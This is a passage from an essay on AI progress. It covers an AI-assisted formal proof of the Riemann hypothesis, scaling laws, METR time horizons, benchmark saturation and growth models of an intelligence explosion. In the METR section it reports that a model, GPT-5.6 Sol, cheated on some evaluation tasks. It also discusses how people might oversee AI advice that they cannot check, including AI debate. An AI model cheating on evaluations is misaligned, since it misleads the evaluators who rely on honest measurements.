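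Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which checked one another's arguments and ran thousands of numerical tests. After that, he mostly offered encouragement, which seems to have helped the model overcome its doubts that it could make progress. The model succeeded by combining two recent lines of research with a paper from 2000.

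Three weeks after the announcement, the number theorist Youness Lamzouri presented the result to a general mathematical audience at the Max Planck Institute in Bonn, in a talk called *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*. James Maynard of Oxford told Joseph Howlett's magazine that the problem had needed a real new idea and now seemed to have one.

 

The same Scientific American article, *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, also reports Maynard's view that there was "no pathway" from these methods to the Riemann hypothesis. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the critical line would not prove the hypothesis, because infinitely many zeros could include exceptions too rare to affect the percentage.

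In October OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which every zero lies at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where zeros can occur. Mathematicians had expected any proof to need new concepts, but this one needed none, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The number theorist Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, whose techniques the proof partly uses, were among the experts who worked through it. Radziwiłł said most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

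### Seventeen million lines

The timing of the Riemann hypothesis proof surprised nearly everyone, though few were surprised that the hypothesis was true, since most mathematicians already believed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

The proof that Alpöge released on November 20 was Lean code with no readable paper. Williams estimates that its 17 million lines exceed all the Lean code that people have ever written. Yet the checking took about a day. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain the language and its shared library of mathematics declared "full confidence" in the proof. They gave four reasons:

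1. The library already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the library's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that one independently written checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

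Experts struggled to understand the claimed proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the short outline Alpöge published with the code made no sense to them. One wrote that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made the claim worth taking seriously. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Even Alpöge had not mastered all the mathematics involved. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and prominent advocate of Lean, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

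*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard and describes how quickly the position began to change. Within ten days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page explanation that AI systems had written at his direction. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State produced a 73-page account that lists the steps still taken on trust. The company Axiom extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions, though its result depends on three published theorems that it has not yet formalised. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths) reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear about the proof.

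Alpöge's code was correct but unreadable. A human-written manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, which appeared the same day, claimed to prove the same hypothesis in 940 pages of readable, ordinary mathematics. Readers using AI reported problems within hours. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the manuscript into Lean, and according to McBurnett they found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also found that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so Masullo has not proved it.

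### Whether a proof has to be understood

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof in the full sense must be something people can understand and share. Each reader can go through the argument alone, they say, and so has a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. For most of history, proving a theorem also required grasping the ideas that make it true. Mathematicians came to treat formal proofs as the ideal because such proofs make every step explicit. De Toffoli and Duede think the many formal proofs now written by machines should make mathematicians reconsider what they want from a proof.

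This is persuasive about what mathematicians value, but less persuasive about the reasons to believe a result. Anyone can download Alpöge's code and run a checker, or write a new one, as several people did. They must trust their software and hardware, but mathematicians already rely on arguments they haven't read. The classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, fills well over 10,000 journal pages, and nearly everyone who uses it relies on other people's work. Requiring a proof to be intelligible would also have the odd result that Alpöge's argument fell short of a proof in November but might become one next year, without a line changing, because somebody had learned to follow it.

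An opaque proof can still be useful. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the hypothesis. Those results now hold outright, even if no one can explain why the hypothesis is true.

Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, expects mathematicians to shift their effort from producing proofs to digesting them. In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in summer 2026, which McBurnett quotes, he argued that the profession should give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". The proof that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree is a good precedent. Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument for it in 1799, but the argument had a gap and most mathematicians ignored it.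 Niels Henrik Abel proved the theorem in six pages in 1824.

Tao and the two philosophers agree that mathematicians ultimately want understanding, but they differ over what to call a result before anyone understands it. Tao's position seems more useful because it separates whether a result is true from why it is true, and in November mathematicians could answer only the first question. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, had not decided whether to pay. The institute wrote its rules before AI could do such work.

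### A difference in kind, or only length?

People could check the Riemann proof given enough time, so only its length puts them behind machines at this task. At ten seconds a line, a person working full time would need about 24 years to read its 17 million lines, and about five months to read the shortened version. Reading that fast would bring little understanding, but the drop in reading time shows how much easier the proof became to check in ten days.

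Whether people could have found the proof is harder to judge. Gowers offers a way to think about it in his comments on the Erdős problem. He imagines measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take $k$ bits of information, and the expert needs a time $t$ to finish once they are known, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^{k} + t,$$

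because an expert without the hints could try every possible series. "Look for a counterexample" might be a one-bit hint, though Gowers would count it as more when nearly everyone expects a proof. Each further bit doubles the search. A million times as many experts could therefore make up for only about 20 missing bits, since $2^{20}$ is about a million. If a proof needs 60 bits more than a single expert could search through, no practical number of experts would find it by trial and error.

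Gowers guessed that the Erdős counterexample needs a fairly short series of hints. If so, the model's advantage was patience and wide knowledge, and a large enough group of mathematicians could have matched it. He suspected that the best human proofs in the area need a much longer series of hints. He also predicted that AI would soon solve problems that people could not easily dismiss as easier than they had looked, and the Riemann hypothesis fits that prediction well. Nobody has estimated how many hints its proof needs. Alpöge also supplied some of them while guiding Claude for months, though he says it "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof is therefore poor evidence of what either Claude or people could have found alone.

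The evidence so far suggests that these results are hard to understand because of their length rather than a difference in kind. Every earlier 2026 result in this group turned out to rest on ideas that specialists could follow, and the Riemann proof is quickly getting shorter. But AI did much of the shortening and wrote much of the explanation, so a clear document doesn't show that a person has understood the proof. A better test would be to ask number theorists working without AI to reconstruct the main steps or say which of them would fail if some assumption changed. If they still couldn't after years of study and good teaching, the case for a difference in kind would be much stronger.

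Yates calls the proof mathematics' version of AlphaGo's move 37. The comparison captures how surprising the proof was, but move 37 was easier to study because it was a single move, and Go players could try the idea in their own games the next day.

### Weak spots

The same systems are much less impressive at some related tasks. Tao described AI's record at explaining mathematics as "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and rush through the interesting ones. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture used a needlessly subtle argument. The model behind OpenAI's October release failed on most of the problems it was given.

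A program with superhuman skill can also have weaknesses that a beginner would notice. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. The search showed that KataGo misjudges the safety of its own stones when they form a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned to exploit this flaw and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. The flaw had not shown up in years of victories over professionals because they don't normally play that way.

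### Where no checker exists

People can judge a machine's Go play by the final score and check its mathematical proofs with the software Lean. Most questions in politics, business and philosophy have no comparable test, and in biology or economics a test may take years. Without the Lean code, experts would have had only Alpöge's outline, and they would probably have dismissed a correct proof. A superhuman proposal for tax reform might look just as strange, and experts would have no similar way to check it.

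People would also accept wrong proposals. Suppose one in a hundred radical proposals is right, and expert judges correctly classify 90% of both the right and the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, they would accept 9 of the 10 right ones and 99 of the 990 wrong ones, so only about 8% of what they accepted would be right. Slightly better judges do not remove this problem, but a checker that almost never errs does.

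People may reasonably trust a system because its earlier advice worked out. But such a record takes time to build where results come slowly, and KataGo shows that a system with a long record can still have a serious flaw. The lack of a checker also affects training. In the remark that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Developers can reward a model for a proof that compiles, but they have no such signal for wise political advice. AI may therefore improve more slowly in fields without a checker, where people would also find it hardest to tell whether it had surpassed them.

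One proposed substitute is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides while a person judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. However, the debaters could support their claims with quotations from the story, and the researchers had the right answers, which nobody has for questions beyond every human expert.

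## Do abilities arrive smoothly or in jumps?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived about nine years before forecasters expected it, although the computing power behind AI had grown at a fairly steady rate for more than a decade. Such surprises are compatible with steady growth because computing power smoothly improves average performance over a huge number of small predictions, while the abilities that contribute to this average can appear at very uneven times.

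### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the actual one. Researchers measure the model's error as its loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual token. A model that gives this token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 on it, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of 4.6.

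In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more training compute $C$:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, and increasing it a millionfold halves the loss. Researchers call this relation a scaling law. Scaling laws are the strongest modern case for forecasting from resources, and much better evidence than the biological anchors, because they come from measurements of the machines. Shortly after OpenAI began training GPT-4, it accurately predicted the model's final loss from smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

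But a scaling law describes a particular way of training, and a better way can shift the curve. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of training text. Their model had a quarter as many adjustable numbers as an earlier DeepMind model, used about the same compute and performed better.

Some sceptics treat the smoothness as evidence against an intelligence explosion. El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that the scaling laws contain no inflection point and that research spending buys less and less. By his figures, annual spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion in about five years, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. Neither argument works well. He calculated his loss curve from the growth of compute and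 Kaplan's formula, so it could not have shown an inflection even if one had happened. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit.

### What the average hides

Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a certain kind of arithmetic, and a new model raises the probability it gives to the right answer on those tokens from 5% to 95%. It has gone from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. Its average loss has fallen by only

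$$\frac{\ln(0.95/0.05)}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0003,$$

which nobody would notice on a curve that stands at about 2.

OpenAI correctly predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. But other abilities were harder to predict. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a gamble was wise given the odds, whatever the outcome. Models had been doing worse on this task as they got larger, until GPT-4 abruptly reversed the trend.

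### The dispute over emergence

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit additions right, but accuracy rose sharply at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP of training.

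A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a task has $n$ steps, a model gets each one right with probability $p$, and any mistake ruins the result, then the chance of success is $p^n$. For a task with 50 steps:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all 50 right |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% |
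| 0.98 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 60% |
| 0.999 | 95% |

If a task has 50 steps and every step must be correct, raising the accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.99 makes success more than a hundred times as likely. Counting only finished tasks therefore makes gradual improvement at each step look like almost no progress followed by a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, GPT-3's improvement looked smooth.

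So test scores can jump without a sudden change in the model. But people usually want the finished task, and a payroll program that makes one mistake in 50 steps still pays somebody the wrong amount. Partial credit is also much easier to define once somebody knows the steps. Before May 2026, nobody could have scored a model's partial progress towards the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, because nobody knew that richer number systems would lead to it.

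Later work partly supports both sides. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in smaller models, which let them predict some jumps in models trained with up to about four times as much compute. At current growth rates in physical computing power, that gives roughly a year's warning. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues checked published results and found that performance on specific tasks followed a simple scaling law only 39% of the time.

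Some jumps also involve a new method. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. It first memorised the examples and failed on new ones, then much later began to get the new ones right. It had learned to treat addition as rotation, using sines and cosines, and the circuit for this had formed gradually before the scores jumped. As with the switch from search to elimination on the panel of lamps, performance changed because a better method replaced the old one. Someone who knew what to look for inside the network could have predicted the change, but the researchers knew only because they had already worked out the method.

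### How quickly AI crosses the human range

AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about half a century to get from the level of a human beginner to beating the world champion, and that Go programs took more than thirty years. Recent tests have fallen much faster. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

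ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in Chollet's series, consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported in March that people could solve every puzzle and that leading models scored under 1%. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes November results for GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Changing the setup alone raised Astra's score by about 30 points, so part of a sudden rise may come from people learning how to use a model well.

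These times are not directly comparable with those for chess, because the tests cover different amounts of the human range. A chess program that gained 50 Elo points a year, roughly the average between the late 1960s and 1997, would take 40 years to get from a beginner's rating of 800 to a champion's 2,800. But its expected score against one grandmaster would rise from 10% to 90% in about 15 years, since that takes only 764 points. FrontierMath Tier 4 is more like the test against one grandmaster, because its problems are all very hard.

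A fairer comparison with chess would start from a lower level of ability. In 2020 GPT-3 got fewer than a third of two-digit multiplications right, and six years later a model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This progress is still several times faster than the progress in chess.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to avoid the ceiling of a single test by measuring how long a task a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that can be written as

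$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, that chance is one half. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

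The 50-step example suggests why horizons might grow exponentially. If any mistake ends the task, a model that is 90% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing about 7 steps. At 99% accuracy, the same chance extends to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 690. Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the horizon about ten times as long. Real agents also notice and correct some of their mistakes, and the 2025 paper attributes the growth partly to this.

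| When METR or others reported it | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | About 110 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 to more than 270 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information and puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, down from about seven months between 2019 and early 2025. The horizon's growth has therefore risen from about 3.3-fold a year to about tenfold.

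Someone who started from o3 and assumed a doubling every seven months would have predicted a time horizon of about 10 hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was in use. A doubling every four months gives about 35 hours, close to a working week. Growth has clearly sped up. Cotra, who now works at METR, expected it to speed up but still set her forecast too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she says that her median forecast in January was 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours the next month.

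The exact horizons are much less reliable than the trend. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks then in use took people 16 hours or more, and that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Sol's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. One untested bias is that METR's most skilled people may have attempted the longest tasks, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and the doubling time wrong as well.

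A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models' horizons were moving through this range in 2023 and 2024, which may have exaggerated their progress. This can't explain the faster growth since then, because recent horizons are far above 30 minutes.

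### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that analysts can compare models even after they outgrow a particular test. The statistical idea behind it comes from school examinations. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each test item $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$, and the chance of success is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}},$$

where $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. On Epoch's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since taken the top places.

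Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Its paper *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the index, METR's horizon and a set of mathematics tests. All three were best described by two straight lines, one for models that reason before answering and one for models that don't. (For METR's horizon, a straight line means steady exponential growth.) Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, which used unusual programming problems and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

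Several accelerating curves fitted almost as well as the two lines, so the data did not show whether growth had sped up once or kept speeding up. A check on the later figures suggests no second bend in the best public score. It rose by 24 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154, in November 2025. At that rate, it would have reached 168 in September 2026, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's actual 166. The check is rough because Epoch changed its statistical method in 2026, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

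Progress at Anthropic may have sped up again. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's progress on the index had roughly doubled since October 2025. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's progress could have doubled while the public record stayed steady if Anthropic was catching up with the leaders for part of that time. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that whether progress seems to speed up at all can depend on the choice of measure.

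### Checkable tasks and real work

Most of these measures come from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Even between these two fields, a model's abilities can differ in ways that a single overall score doesn't show. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch's index but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Horizons vary far more between fields. METR (2026) notes that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making real coffee was about two minutes.

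METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR to use, and its staff judged none useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Yet Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to establish a trend.

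Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that Epoch's staff do. None met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared estimates extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on the research tasks their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while the extrapolated estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. He found that the gap was growing.

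Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat a one-week horizon as equal to a week of an employee's work. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the 80% threshold. If a fifth of the tasks that staff assign are impossible or too vague, no system can complete more than 80% of them. His estimates also convert index scores into horizons, which adds error. Both sets of figures could be accurate for their own tasks, in which case progress on checkable work has been faster than progress on everything else.

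### What each camp could have forecast

A hardware-focused analyst could have forecast the aggregate measures fairly well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss before finishing the model, and a straight line extended from 2025 comes within two points of Epoch's 2026 index score. Large increases in resources have also produced fewer abrupt leaps than some people feared. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasons to expect an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but he found that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, with no very large jump, despite several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

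The acceleration in 2024 is harder for this camp to claim as evidence for its view, because it coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Capability-focused analysts had expected new methods to matter, but they could not predict from this when the change would come or that it would roughly double the rate of progress.

Forecasts of particular abilities have been much worse, even over short periods. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The forecasters expected the best score to be about 13% by June 2022. It was 50%, because Google had trained a model on more mathematical text, let it write out its working and taken the most common of many answers. The techniques were simple, but general trends in computing power did not indicate that they would work so well together on this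 test.

### Measuring above the human range

A scale based on human working time only works if people can do the tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the human times in its newer set of tasks are mostly estimates. For a task that nobody has completed, even an estimate means little. Mathematicians tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, for example, but calling it a 167-year task, or a task of many thousands of working years, would not help compare two machines that could both prove it.

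Percentage scores become useless sooner. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score close to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so a later model can score at most 2.4 points higher, however much better it is. An index that combines such tests has the same problem once the best models score nearly perfectly on all of them.

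Chess has no human ceiling because programs can play one another, and their Elo ratings have climbed far above any human's. This might also work for hacking and defending computers, where one system's success is another's failure, but there is no obvious opponent in medicine or philosophy. Unsolved problems also provide a scale without a human ceiling. OpenAI's October model solved fewer than 10% of those it was given, so scores can still rise a long way. But nobody knows how hard an open problem is until somebody solves it, so going from 10% to 20% could take a slightly better model or a far better one.

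## Does better thinking speed up progress itself?

Human researchers did most of the work behind the progress that METR and Epoch AI have measured. If machines took over that work and each one designed a better successor, as Good expected, the pace might rise with every round. It might also fall, because the easiest improvements tend to come first.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky described this in 2013 as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment and identified it as the key issue in Good's argument. A laboratory uses thinking to build a better AI, then uses the additional or better thinking from that AI to build the next one. The outcome depends on how much extra thinking each round supplies compared with how much more the next round needs.

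Hanson raised the main objection in 1998, in his comments on Vinge. Some people, he wrote, imagine an engineer whose only task is to keep making itself 1% smarter. If the first round takes a week, the task never gets harder, and each round goes 1% faster than the last, the engineer becomes infinitely intelligent after 101 weeks. Hanson thought the task would get harder. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so each further year of schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers improve more slowly the longer they practise. Average IQ scores rose steadily over the twentieth century, but the rise didn't accelerate. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' design tasks also got harder.

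That last example is doubtful because, by Moravec's figures from the same year, the doubling time of computing power had fallen from two years to one. All the examples also concern people whose brains stayed much the same, so they are weaker evidence about researchers that can change their own design.

Hanson argued separately that if better thinking makes certain calculations cheaper, world output jumps once, but this doesn't imply that output will grow any faster afterwards.

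### The standard growth model

Most recent models of an intelligence explosion come from the economics of growth. They start with a single equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}.$$

Here $A$ is some measure of the AI's capability, $t$ is time, $k$ sets the initial pace, and $r$ is the strength of the feedback. The left side is the speed at which capability rises. If $r$ is 1, doubling $A$ doubles that speed, and growth is exponential. Doubling $A$ more than doubles the speed if $r$ is above 1, and less than doubles it if $r$ is below 1.

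Suppose $A$ is 1 at the start and $k$ is 1 per year. For any $r$ other than 1, the solution is

$$A(t) = \left[1 + (1-r)t\right]^{1/(1-r)}.$$

With $r = 0.8$ this becomes $(1 + 0.2t)^5$, and with $r = 1.2$ it becomes $1/(1 - 0.2t)^5$.

| Years | $r = 0.8$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
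| 5 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

With $r = 1.2$, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. With $r = 0.8$, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, and $A$ has only reached 32 after five years. But after one year, the two paths are still close enough that they would be hard to tell apart with a rough measure of capability.

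The value of $r$ comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

$L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, to allow for researchers who duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress only by a factor of $2^{0.7}$, or about 1.6. The exponent $\beta$ is positive and measures how much harder new ideas become to find as $A$ rises. With a fixed number of human researchers, this model doesn't even produce exponential growth.

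The picture changes when AI supplies the labour. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, and let $C$ be the computing power that runs the AI researchers. A company that doubles $A$ can run twice as many researchers on the same chips, so $L = CA$. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

If $C$ stays constant, this is the equation we started with, where $k = \delta C^{\lambda}$ and $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. Growth speeds up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, that is, if the extra researchers from each improvement more than make up for the extra difficulty of the next one. For example, $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.5$ give an $r$ of 1.2, and swapping the two values gives 0.8.

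Hanson's point about easy gains is that $\beta$ may be large. His point about one-time gains is also correct in this model. If every human researcher suddenly became twice as productive, progress would speed up for a while, then slow again as ideas became harder to find. An explosion requires progress itself to keep raising productivity.

Nobody knows whether $\lambda$ or $\beta$ is larger for AI research. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, working with the research group Forethought, estimated the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ at 1.2, but considered anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible. That range includes both an explosion, which requires a ratio above 1, and a steady slowdown.

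### More researchers or better ones

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a rise in $A$ in this model only lets the same chips do more work of the same quality, so the AI never gets smarter. He calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. It could produce a collective superintelligence, but nothing in the equations would turn that into a quality superintelligence.

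Modellers have a good reason for this choice, since they can measure efficiency, while nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence. Ord accepts that the model may serve as a lower bound, because a company could also use its AI researchers to make the next system more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that helped more. But he concludes that an actual intelligence explosion still needs to be modelled.

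He also shows that the equation can mislead, because a modeller could have chosen many others. Whenever $r$ is above 1, it gives what Ord calls singular growth, in which $A$ becomes infinite at a definite date. Under other rules, $A$ eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, if $dA/dt = A \log A$, then $A$ grows as an exponential of an exponential. Something like this could occur if $A$ is the number of AI researchers and the others' discoveries raise each one's contribution slightly, in proportion to $\log A$. Kurzweil preferred this rule for the same reason in 2003.

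Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real-world quantity to become infinite. Supporters of these models think only that the curve could fit well for a time, during which capability could rise by many orders of magnitude.

### Generation time

Companies improve AI in rounds, although the standard model treats progress as continuous. Ord calls the length of a round, from one system to its improved successor, the generation time. It varies with the kind of improvement. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, better pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text) takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades.

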